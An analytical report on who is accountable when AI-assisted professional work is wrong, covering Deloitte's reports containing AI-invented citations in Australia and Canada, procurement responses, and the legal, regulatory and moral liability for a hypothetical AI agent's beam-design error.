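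Deloitte was slow to give its client, the employment department, a full account. According to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, Deloitte wrote on 22 August that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only", which the invented quotation later disproved. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that AI had caused the errors and that its client knew this. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied six days later that nobody had told the department AI was the cause. She noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI, and demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, which was 22% of the fee. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded it.

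On 3 October the department published a revised report, which disclosed the use of AI for the first time. In its letter about the changes, Deloitte mentioned only the code-analysis tools that the department had approved and did not mention disclosing the tools that had produced the false citations.

Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that the revised version contained new citation errors. Two academics also complained that Deloitte seemed to have replaced references to nonexistent works with references to real works of little relevance. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another corrected version, from February 2026, but not what changed.

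### Where the review failed

Deloitte has given two accounts of its checking. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. Chief executive Joanne Gorton wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), sent on 14 October, that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both could be true if somebody read the output but skipped steps that the firm requires. Deloitte did not identify in either account who should have checked the references.

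| Question | What the documents establish | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the false references come from? | Deloitte gave AI a source list and draft citations to complete, and later confirmed that AI had caused errors | The drafts had gaps, which the AI filled with invented details |
| Where did the false quotation come from? | AI shortened a summary of the Amato case, and the published summary contained errors | The AI added the quotation while shortening; it could have been in the earlier summary |
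| Did anyone check against the sources? | Training told staff to do so, and some errors got through | Nobody opened every source, since a search for Crawford's books would have failed |
| Did the team know the rules? | The whole team had training, and the firm had a policy on telling clients | Staff may not have thought of formatting as AI use that needed disclosing |

The rush to finish the Final Report in July can't fully explain the errors, because Deloitte also had to correct citations in the Statement it had issued in June. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show a plan for the client to send its edits by the end of 2 July and for Deloitte to review them the next day, with the report dated 4 July. The department did not catch the errors either, although it had the Final Report for six weeks before publishing it on 14 August, the date given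 by Region.

### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte maintains that the corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". But Rudge argues, in an article reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), that nobody can trust the recommendations, because AI did the core analysis and Deloitte did not disclose this at first.

Both positions are too broad, because some findings depend on their citations more than others. A reader can test a finding by removing the false citation and checking what evidence still supports it.

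If Deloitte found that the code suspends a payment in a case where the law requires an official to decide, the evidence would be the code and the law, and the finding would hold even if all the academic references were removed. Much of the review probably relied on the same kind of evidence, since Deloitte's job was to compare the code with the law.

A finding that based its account of the law on the invented quotation might still be correct, but nobody could rely on it until someone had read the real judgment and worked through the reasoning again.

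The Carney article is a less clear case. According to the journalist's query, Deloitte cited it to support building the software in modules, whereas the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", which concerns the conditions attached to welfare payments. The article therefore probably neither supports nor refutes the recommendation. Modular software may still be a good idea, but the department would have only the consultants' opinion to rely on.

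The main conclusion has some outside support. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* notes that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found the cancellation of payments under the framework unlawful. The two investigations were not entirely independent, though. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* records that department staff had told the Ombudsman in November 2024 about potentially unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman's finding also doesn't show that each of Deloitte's recommendations is sound.

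Rudge's argument that AI did the core analysis is weaker than it sounds, because the department had agreed to AI support for that work and AI analysis can be sound if people check it properly. A better reason for distrust is that carelessness with references is evidence of carelessness elsewhere. Suppose 10% of teams check their analysis badly, and half of those teams also let invented references through, compared with 2% of careful teams. Among 1,000 teams, 50 careless ones and 18 careful ones would then publish invented references. A client who found some should raise its estimate of the chance that the analysis was badly checked from 10% to 74% (50 ÷ 68). These numbers are made up, but the estimate would rise with any realistic ones.

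Deloitte could have answered this doubt by having outsiders check a random sample of the code analysis against the code and the law. Instead, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called an independent review. The letter reporting the review's outcome lists corrected citations, a corrected case summary and edits for clarity, but doesn't mention repeating any of the analysis. The Department of Finance later asked how independent the investigators were of the project team, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

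If Deloitte is right that its findings never depended on the false references, the references only made the report look better researched. Rudge calls them "tokens of legitimacy". The findings may still be correct, but the original report misled readers about how much research supported them.

### Newfoundland and Labrador

In November 2025 the Independent, a Canadian news outlet, found similar errors in a Deloitte report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 526-page report on the health workforce that cost nearly C$1.6 million. The report cited papers that don't exist and credited real researchers with work they had not done. It named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author of one invented paper along with six other people, only three of whom she had worked with.

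Deloitte Canada responded that it stood behind its recommendations, that AI had supported "a small number of research citations", and that the corrections did not affect the findings. The last claim is harder to accept than the Australian one, because the Independent found that the report had based conclusions in cost-effectiveness analyses on invented papers.

Suppose a province is considering paying each nurse a C$2,000 yearly bonus to stay, and replacing a nurse who leaves costs C$60,000. A cited paper reports that such bonuses cut yearly resignations from 12% to 8% of nurses. Each resignation avoided would then cost 2,000 ÷ 0.04 = C$50,000, so the bonus would save money. If the true reduction is 2 percentage points, each resignation avoided costs C$100,000 and the bonus loses money. If the paper doesn't exist, the province has no figure for the reduction and can't conclude that the bonus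 would save money. Replacing the citation would help only if the new paper supported the same number. Outsiders can't tell from the published accounts how many of Deloitte's conclusions depended on invented papers, but the firm could show this by publishing the calculations with and without them.

### Which step would have caught each error

| Error | Check that would have caught it | Rough time |
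|---|---|---|
| Crawford's nonexistent books | Search a library catalogue | 5 minutes each |
| False title for Carney's article | Open the journal at the cited page | 5 minutes |
| Carney's article cited for a point about software | Read the cited passage | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Invented quotation from a judge | Search the judgment for the quoted words | 10 minutes |
| Invented paper behind a cost figure | Find the paper and compare the figure | 30 minutes, plus new calculations if it doesn't exist |
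| Code analysis that misreads a legal rule | Have a second person compare the code with the law | Hours or days |

The times are estimates. Suppose the whole Australian report had 150 separate references. At 5 minutes each, finding them would take 12.5 hours. If 15 were hard to find and took another half hour each, the total would be 20 hours. Checking that the sources supported the text in 300 places, at 10 minutes each, would take another 50 hours. At A$250 an hour, the first 20 hours would cost A$5,000, or about 1% of the fee. All 70 hours would cost A$17,500, which is 4% of the fee and less than a fifth of what Deloitte refunded.

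Deloitte could also have run a quicker check. It had given the AI tools a complete source list, so a short program could have flagged every reference in the output that wasn't on the list. This would probably have taken less than an hour, though it would have missed any mistakes in the list itself. Ordinary reference software would have been safer in the first place, because it formats stored details and doesn't make up new ones.

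None of these checks would have found a mistake in the code analysis, and known cases give little idea of how common such mistakes are. Rudge could spot a false book because he knew the supposed author's work, but he had never seen the code and could not have spotted a wrong assumption in it. Suppose that AI introduces a serious error into 100 consulting reports, of which 20 contain invented references and 80 contain wrong assumptions or calculations. If outsiders notice half of the invented references and one in 50 of the other errors, the public learns of 10 reports with invented references and one or two with a faulty analysis. Invented references would then appear to be almost all of the problem, although they made up only a fifth of it.

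### What binds a consultant who holds no licence

The people who wrote these reports had no licence to lose, so they answered to their firm and their client. By December 2025 the Australian partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte, and the head of the employment department, Natalie James, believed the firm had disciplined staff. But Deloitte named nobody, so a future client can't find out who did the work. Even if the firm had named them, these sanctions would not stop a consultant from selling similar work elsewhere.

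The Australian government can punish Deloitte through its contracts. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) describes a Supplier Code of Conduct, in force since July 2024. Under the code, a supplier may have to fix a problem, or may lose a contract or the chance to bid. Suppliers must also report events that could harm the government's reputation. Deloitte told the department that it didn't consider the errors, or the press coverage of them, to be such an event.

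These powers can hurt a smaller firm. In August 2024 the Department of Finance suspended McNair yellowSquares from its panel of approved consultants after incidents that an investigator later blamed on one employee who had broken company policy. The company dismissed the employee and tightened its data checks, and its managing director resigned. The suspension lasted just over a year.

Suspending Deloitte would be much more disruptive for the government. In the second half of 2025 the firm held at least four other federal consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, including one for A$9.1 million with the Department of Finance itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), officials in December were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers and still investigating whether it had broken the code. The Department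 of Finance's later briefing mentions no breaches in its reports to the Senate, but those reports cover only contracts of A$2 million or more, and Deloitte's contract for the report on the framework was too small to be included.

Contracts also protect mainly the people who sign them. Deloitte wrote in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) that it accepted "no duty of care to any other person or entity" besides the government. It therefore accepted none to the jobseekers whose payments the system could stop. Engineers also limit who may rely on their reports, but doing so doesn't release them from their profession's duty to the public.

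### New contract terms

Australia has since tightened its contracts. According to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), suppliers must now declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The department was also changing its standard contracts to make consultants fully responsible for their services whether or not they use AI, and expected to finish by the end of March 2026. Its new work orders for consulting panels require suppliers permitted to use AI to use only approved systems, check the output and keep detailed records.

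Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* reports that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador began a review of AI in government procurement. Federal officials kept a separate contract with Deloitte, citing the conditions on AI use that they include in all contracts.

Australian politicians who wanted stronger parliamentary control over consulting contracts have had less success. Tadros (2026), in *Government rejects bid to allow politicians to kill consulting deals*, reports that the government refused to let a parliamentary committee cancel large consultancy contracts. In Parliament of Australia's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Public Consultancy and Services Contracts Bill 2025* (2026), a Senate committee recommended against passing a bill on a similar committee.

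Under the new work orders, using an unapproved AI tool to complete citations would breach the contract. This is an improvement, because Deloitte had previously broken only its own policy on disclosure to clients. The requirement to check AI output may change less, since Deloitte had already trained its staff to check it and wrote that they had. A more useful clause would make the consultant deliver a copy of every cited source with the relevant passage marked. The client could then open 20 of them at random in under two hours. If 10% of the references were false, the client would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one before publishing the report.

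## Who is accountable when AI-assisted work is wrong

Deloitte refunded part of its fee for the Australian report, which settled who would bear some of the cost but not who was to blame. Accountability involves at least five questions, which can have different answers: who is morally to blame, who can lose a licence, who owes damages, who pays in practice, and who must explain the mistake and repair the harm.

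Take the beam that an AI agent modelled with fixed ends although the drawing showed pins, which left the design too weak. Suppose a builder installs it in an office building, and two years later part of the ceiling falls and injures a visitor.

| Question | Engineer who signed | Her firm | Client | AI vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame? | She is, if she could have caught the mistake and didn't try | Its managers, if they made a proper check impossible | Its managers, if they hid facts or pressed for an unsafe shortcut | Its staff, if they knew of the fault or should have found it |
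| Who can lose a licence? | She can | It can, where the regulator licenses firms | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |
| Who owes damages? | She may, if she was negligent | It usually does, if she was negligent or it broke its contract | It may owe the visitor, and recover less itself, if it ignored warning signs | It may, for negligence or, in some countries, for a defective product |
| Who pays in practice? | Often little, if the firm's insurance covers the claim | The firm pays the first part and its insurer the rest | It bears any loss it cannot recover | It may pay its customers no more than the limit in its contract |
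| Who must explain and repair? | She explains her decisions and warns of any danger | It rechecks other work done with the same tool | It closes the building and arranges repairs | It warns its customers and corrects the software |

### Licences and firms' duties

PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, can discipline an engineer whose AI-assisted work is wrong, and she cannot defend herself by blaming the software. Read literally, this rule is harsh on an engineer who checked carefully but missed a defect that only the vendor could see. The complaints committee would probably be more lenient, because it has to decide whether she met professional standards. Proving that she did what a prudent engineer would have done should help her.

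PEGNL also issues permits to engineering firms and gives them separate duties. A firm must:

- decide which AI tools and workflows its staff may use;
- set up quality checks on the output and audit its AI systems regularly;
- provide training and resources;
- deal with employees who don't follow the guideline.

The committee can therefore examine the firm's conduct as well as the engineer's. If the firm bought the agent without testing it, disciplining only the engineer would leave her successor with the same untested tool.

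An engineer can also be responsible for work done with AI that she never used herself. MGM Law's *Release of Engineers and Geoscientists of British Columbia Practice Advisory* (2025) points out that engineers in British Columbia must apply the same standard of care to delegated work as if they had used the AI tool themselves. If a junior has an AI agent model a beam without telling the senior engineer who signs the work, she is still responsible for it. She should ask how the junior produced each model, which is easier if the firm has a list of approved tools.

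Discipline has little effect on the other two parties, since neither the vendor nor the client normally holds an engineering licence. PEGNL also has no authority to decide legal liability, which it leaves to the courts, so even a successful complaint against the engineer would not pay the visitor's medical bills.

### Who owes damages

Few disputes about AI have reached the courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group, published a legal statement on how English law would probably deal with them. Its drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, consider harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind judges, but they have adopted earlier UKJT statements on other technologies, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

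Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that contracts will generally decide how the companies involved share liability among themselves. (Whittaker is a solicitor who advised on the statement, so he is well informed but not neutral about its merits.) The building's owner has a contract with the engineering firm, and the firm has one with the vendor. The visitor has no contract with any of them and would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm.

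The visitor can't sue the AI agent, because it is not a legal person. For the same reason, the firm can't be vicariously liable for the agent as an employer is for an employee's wrongs, though it can be vicariously liable for the engineer who carelessly relied on the agent. She therefore normally has to find a person or company that was careless.

Non-delegable duties are an exception. A hospital, for example, has a duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital is likely to be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it was not negligent in using the tool. The hospital may then claim a contribution from the developer if the developer was at fault. An engineer's ordinary duty is to take reasonable care, so this exception would probably not help the visitor against the engineering firm.

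A vendor's liability depends on what it sold. The UKJT thinks that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but that the developer of a general-purpose model usually is not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A company that sells an agent for structural analysis knows that errors in its output could injure people, whereas the company that supplied the underlying language model can argue that it never offered a tool for designing beams. That argument will become weaker as more engineers openly use general models for calculations, because it is hard to claim that a common use was unforeseeable.

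The visitor must also prove causation, usually by showing that she would not have been hurt but for someone's carelessness. This is fairly easy for the beam, because an engineer who checked it by hand would have got 160 kilonewton-metres instead of the agent's 107 and found the mistake. It is harder if, through carelessness, the builder also left out some bolts and a supplier delivered weak steel. If any two of these three faults were enough to bring the ceiling down, it would have fallen even without the engineer's mistake, and the builder and the supplier could each say the same about their own. The UKJT sees no reason why courts couldn't then ask whether each party materially contributed to the damage, as they already do in some industrial disease cases.

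To find out why an agent chose fixed ends, experts may rerun its instructions under different conditions (Mills & Reeve, *FutureProof*, 2026), if the instructions and the same version of the agent are still available.

The client's own conduct can reduce the damages it recovers. The real beam would sag by 85 millimetres, which someone would probably notice. If the building manager saw the ceiling bulge and kept the office open, a court could reduce the owner's damages for contributory negligence. The visitor might also have a claim against the owner for failing to keep her safe.

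### Careless use and careless refusal

English courts start from the test in Bolam, a 1957 medical case, when they assess professional negligence. A professional is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of opinion in her profession accepts as proper. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* applies both cases to AI and predicts that the standard will change as the tools become more reliable.

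Most ways to be negligent with AI involve skipping an earlier step in the process, such as investigating the tool, testing it or checking its output. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the UKJT's view that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output "is likely to be found negligent". The courts have already criticised lawyers for this. Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence lessons from Ayinde* concludes from two English cases that failing to verify AI-generated material may breach a lawyer's standard of care.

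The UKJT also thinks professionals could be negligent for *not* using AI. Its examples include a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost, and an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in a huge number of similar transactions. In both examples, AI would have found something people tend to miss.

An engineering equivalent might be a program that compares every support in a structural model with the drawings. Suppose that one model in 200 has a wrong support that the engineer's other checks miss, that correcting such an error after construction costs $100,000 on average, and that the program finds 80% of these errors. It then saves an average of (1 ÷ 200) × 0.80 × $100,000 = $400 per model. If running it costs $40 per model and false alarms take up $75 of the engineer's time, she would have trouble justifying not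 using it.

A favourable calculation doesn't by itself make her negligent, because the court would want evidence of what competent engineers do. The Bolam test protects her if hardly any of them use the program, but probably doesn't if nearly all do. In between, there could be a long period when engineers may reasonably either use it or not, because a responsible body of opinion need not be a majority.

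Following even a universal practice isn't a perfect defence. In the T. J. Hooper case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios for receiving weather reports, even though such radios were not yet standard on tugs. The Bolitho test could lead an English court to a similar result if a whole profession refused to use a cheap, well-tested check for no good reason.

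Some professionals prefer to avoid AI altogether. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, England's senior civil judge describes a school of thought that AI is dangerous and people must avoid it, and notes that the same approach could apply to engineers. An engineer who avoids AI is probably safe from a negligence claim today if her conventional checks are good, but she may be less safe in five years. The ACEC Research Institute similarly expects that people in future disputes may ask why an engineering firm did not use an AI-assisted review.

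A duty to use AI would not excuse careless use of it. An engineer could meet that duty and still take care by doing her own calculation and then running the program as an extra check. If her client refuses to let her upload the drawings, she can explain what the program might find and record the refusal. The UKJT's example for solicitors also concerns advice. The solicitor is at fault for failing to tell a client that an AI tool might help review a large volume of documents.

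### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes clear that software is a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones.

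The directive covers less than the word "liability" might suggest:

| Loss | Can the person claim from the vendor under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor's broken leg and lost earnings | Yes | She is a natural person, and the earnings are a loss that results from her injury |
| Her laptop, which she uses for work and at home | Yes | The directive excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes |
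| Work files on that laptop | No | It excludes data used for professional purposes, even if she also uses them privately |
| The damaged building, which a company owns | No | Only natural persons have a right to compensation |
| A private investor's loss after a consultant's AI-assisted market forecast proves wrong | No | This is purely economic loss, with no injury or damage to property or data |

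The last row matters most for consulting, because bad advice usually costs people money without causing physical damage. Clients and others who lose money this way must rely on contract, negligence or other national law.

Where the directive does apply, a vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, or reduce that amount by showing that a third party was also at fault, under the text published by the Council of the EU. If a defect in the agent and the engineer's carelessness together caused the accident, the visitor could recover the full amount from the vendor, which might then seek a contribution from the engineering firm under national law. Warning users about a product's faults doesn't necessarily protect the vendor either, because a warning does not make the product safe.

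The visitor may struggle to prove that software she has never seen is defective. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law has removed this defence.

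The directive does not treat information as a product, so the vendor might also argue that the software worked safely and that wrong information, the bending moment, hurt the visitor. This argument seems weak for a tool sold to design structures, since a wrong bending moment is exactly the danger a buyer expects it to avoid. It is stronger for a general chatbot. Courts will have to decide which tools the argument protects.

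The directive can apply to engineering firms as well as technology companies. It doesn't cover services as such, so an engineer's advice is not a product. But its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a firm that builds its own structural agent could be strictly liable for defects in it. A firm could also be strictly liable for supplying a faulty digital file that controls a steel-cutting machine, because the directive counts such files as products.

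Time limits are a particular problem for buildings. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. If a vendor released the agent in January 2027 and the ceiling fell in 2038, the visitor would be too late to claim, even if the builder had installed the beam only in 2029. The limit extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but this would not cover a leg broken by a falling ceiling, even if the structural fault took years to appear.

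### National differences

Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late October that progress was uneven, with Spain still at an early stage. Germany published its new act on 27 October 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order third parties such as software and service providers to disclose evidence. An engineering firm that has not been sued could therefore have to hand over its logs in a case against the vendor.

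Italy has adopted a separate decree on AI, in force since 30 September 2026. Its measures for people harmed by AI systems include disclosure of evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and the right to claim directly against a liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

The EU planned a broader AI liability directive but dropped it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back. If new rules covered economic loss, which the product rules leave out, they could matter to consultants' clients.

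In the UK, strict liability covers AI in physical products such as robots, but probably not software on its own. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which reviews English law, proposed extending it to software and AI systems. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report should follow late that year, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Until Parliament changes the law, a visitor hurt by the agent in London would probably have to prove negligence, but might not have to if the same version hurt them in Berlin.

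### Who pays

Software contracts commonly cap what a vendor owes each customer, often at the fees that customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the fallen ceiling costs the visitor €200,000 and the company €500,000 in repairs and lost rent. The engineering firm paid €6,000 a year for the agent, and the firm's insurance covers claims above the first €50,000.

If the engineer was negligent, the firm pays €50,000 and its insurer pays €650,000. If the vendor was also at fault, the firm and its insurer might recover €6,000 under the contract, which is less than 1% of the total. The visitor is better off if the directive applies, because the cap does not limit her claim and she can recover the full €200,000 from the vendor.

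If only the vendor was at fault, the building's owner could be worst off. The owner can't claim under the directive because it is a company, and it may have no negligence claim against an engineer who took proper care. Unless it has another claim, such as one for negligence against the vendor, it must bear the €500,000 or claim on its building insurance.

A large engineering firm may be able to negotiate a higher cap or a promise that the vendor will report known defects, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms. PEGNL advises firms to state in their client contracts who is liable for AI-influenced work. Such a clause is useful, but it doesn't bind the visitor or stop a regulator from disciplining the engineer.

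Insurance matters more to most firms than the vendor's terms do. ACEC Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Consulting Engineering Practice* (September 2025) reported that professional liability policies had no exclusion for AI, and that insurers were waiting to see the outcome of litigation. That was the situation in Canada at the time, so a firm elsewhere, or one renewing its policy now, can't rely on it.

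Professional liability insurance generally covers claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened, so a change in the policy could affect old work. If a firm's insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2028, the firm could be uninsured for a beam it designed with AI in 2026. Before renewing, the firm should ask in writing whether the policy covers mistakes that began in AI output, and whether coverage depends on human review. It should also avoid guaranteeing that AI output is error-free, because insurance for negligence may not cover a promise that goes beyond reasonable care.

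### Explaining and repairing

Somebody has to explain and repair the mistake even if nobody was to blame. The engineer who signed can best explain why she accepted the beam, but she may not know why the agent modeled its ends as fixed. The vendor may be the only one who can find out. The firm can explain who approved the tool and how much time it allowed for checking, and the client can explain when its staff first noticed the sag.

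Other buildings may need repairs too. When a human designer makes a mistake, the firm can check that person's other projects, but an agent may have made the same mistake for every customer using the same version. If the firm has used the agent on 30 other buildings and kept the models, a short program can list every beam with fixed ends, and engineers can compare those beams with the drawings. If it kept only the final reports, engineers may have to rebuild all 30 models.

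The vendor should also tell its other customers, who don't know that the ceiling fell. It may hesitate because a warning could invite claims, but waiting may cost it more. Under the directive, a vendor that can still update its software remains responsible for defects caused by a lack of necessary safety updates.

### The responsibility gap

Moral blame is harder to settle than damages, because a legislature can decide that a vendor must pay but can't make it blameworthy by passing a law. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn could cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

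1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires her to be able to predict and influence its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns follows rules that its makers did not write, and neither they nor its operators can fully predict what it will do.
3. So neither the makers nor the operators have enough control over some of the machine's actions.
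4. The machine cannot take responsibility itself.
5. So, for some harms, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close. The second premise fits language models fairly well, because nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to model the ends of the beam as fixed.

A good reply is that the engineer controls her decision to rely on the agent's answer, even if she doesn't control the answer. The agent can't put a beam into a building by itself. Someone has to sign the design, and she can measure, calculate, ask for help or refuse to sign. She also doesn't have to predict the particular mistake. An engineer can't predict which weld a tired welder will get wrong, but she knows that some welds fail and can arrange an inspection. So the first premise is too demanding if it requires her to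 foresee exactly what the agent will do.

This reply depends on her having a real chance to find the mistake. It is also weaker when nobody reviews each output. If an AI system adjusts the gates of a dam every few minutes, no engineer decides whether to rely on each adjustment. Someone still decided to let the system control the gates, but that person may have made a reasonable decision years before the harm.

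AI errors can cause harm even when everyone involved is careful. Suppose an engineer did every check a competent colleague would do, her firm gave her enough time, and the vendor tested the agent thoroughly, yet a rare error got through. Probably nobody deserves blame. The same can happen with a hidden flaw in a steel bar, and people don't usually think someone must be guilty whenever a careful person has an accident.

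The more serious problem is that the visitor might go without compensation in England, because negligence requires fault. The EU's directive is designed to compensate people without proof of fault. Under its preamble, which covers Matthias's kind of case, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. People can therefore be compensated even when no one is to blame, although the defence for undiscoverable defects could still leave the visitor with nothing.

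### Blame without control

The opposite danger is blaming someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

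One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it, so the operators thought it was closed. They made mistakes, and much of the blame fell on them, but the control room's designers had given them misleading information.

A signing engineer could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the drawing, her regulator doesn't accept the software as an excuse, and the vendor's contract limits its liability. Still, she usually has more control than an operator in an emergency, because she can stop for a day or refuse to sign. Elish's idea is useful for spotting when someone may be taking the blame for others, but it doesn't specify how much control a person needs before blaming her is fair.

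Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more exact two-part test, developed mainly for autonomous weapons, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the *tracking* condition, the whole system, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. For the beam, evidence that its ends are pinned should change the design. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

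Having a person press "approve" meets neither condition if she can't tell what she is approving. A firm can also apply both conditions before anything goes wrong, by giving the agent a drawing with unusual supports and seeing whether anyone notices a mistake. The test's weak point is the word "understand", because a firm could send an engineer on a two-hour course and claim that she now understands the agent. Counting how many planted errors she finds would be a better measure.

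### The same beam under three sets of facts

A careless engineer has two days to check the model and has found mistakes by this agent before, but she only glances at the colour plot, sees no red and signs. There is no responsibility gap, because she controlled the decision to rely on the model and could have found the error with one line of arithmetic. She is not a moral crumple zone either, since she had the time, the skill and the drawing. The beam fails the tracking condition because the drawing had no effect on the design, but the failure traces clearly to her.

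The engineer deserves most of the blame, and her regulator could discipline her. Her firm would probably owe damages for her negligence. If the accident happened in the EU and the AI agent was defective, the vendor might owe damages too. It could have to pay the visitor in full, because the engineer's carelessness does not reduce what the vendor owes.

This time the model contains 200 beams, and the firm's schedule gives the engineer ten minutes to review it, or three seconds per beam. She emails her manager that she needs a day. He replies that the client is waiting and that the agent "is usually right", and she signs.

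The reply to Matthias protects the firm too much if it is based only on the signature. The engineer who signed shares the blame because she controlled whether to sign, but the manager controlled whether anyone could check the beams. If the regulator disciplines her and the firm carries on with its ten-minute reviews, she has become a moral crumple zone. PEGNL's separate duties for firms let the regulator ask why the firm's quality checks allowed three seconds for a beam.

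The review of the beam fails the tracking condition because it was shaped by the deadline rather than by the drawing. The failure can be traced to the manager if he understood what the agent could get wrong. If he knew nothing about engineering, the firm's directors are to blame for an arrangement in which one person understood the agent's possible errors and another controlled the schedule. The engineer's email would help to show this, but it would also prove that she knew the review was inadequate when she signed.

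**The vendor hides a known defect.** Its staff know that the agent sometimes changes pinned ends to fixed ends when it imports a certain type of drawing, while the screen still shows pins. They decide not to tell customers until after a big sale. The engineer compares the supports on screen with the drawing and recalculates the 20 most heavily loaded of the 200 beams by hand. The agent's results for those 20 are correct, but the faulty beam is not among them.

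Matthias's argument doesn't apply, because people at the vendor could predict and prevent the error. This is ordinary wrongdoing involving AI. The engineer's case resembles Three Mile Island, because the screen gave her false information about what she was checking. Blaming her alone would make her a moral crumple zone. The staff who understood the defect and hid it caused the failure.

She would have a good defence before PEGNL if competent engineers would also have checked 20 beams, and a poor one if they would have recalculated all 200. A simple program can do that in seconds. The vendor could be liable in negligence in England and, for the visitor's injuries, under the directive in the EU. It could not claim that the defect was undiscoverable, because its own staff had discovered it. English law doesn't normally let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud, so the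 €6,000 cap might not protect the vendor against a claim by the engineering firm.

If the vendor had instead emailed every customer about the defect and the engineer had deleted the message unread, she would bear much of the blame and there would be no claim of fraud. But the vendor might still owe the visitor compensation under the directive, because warning an engineer does not make a defective product safe for the people under the ceiling.
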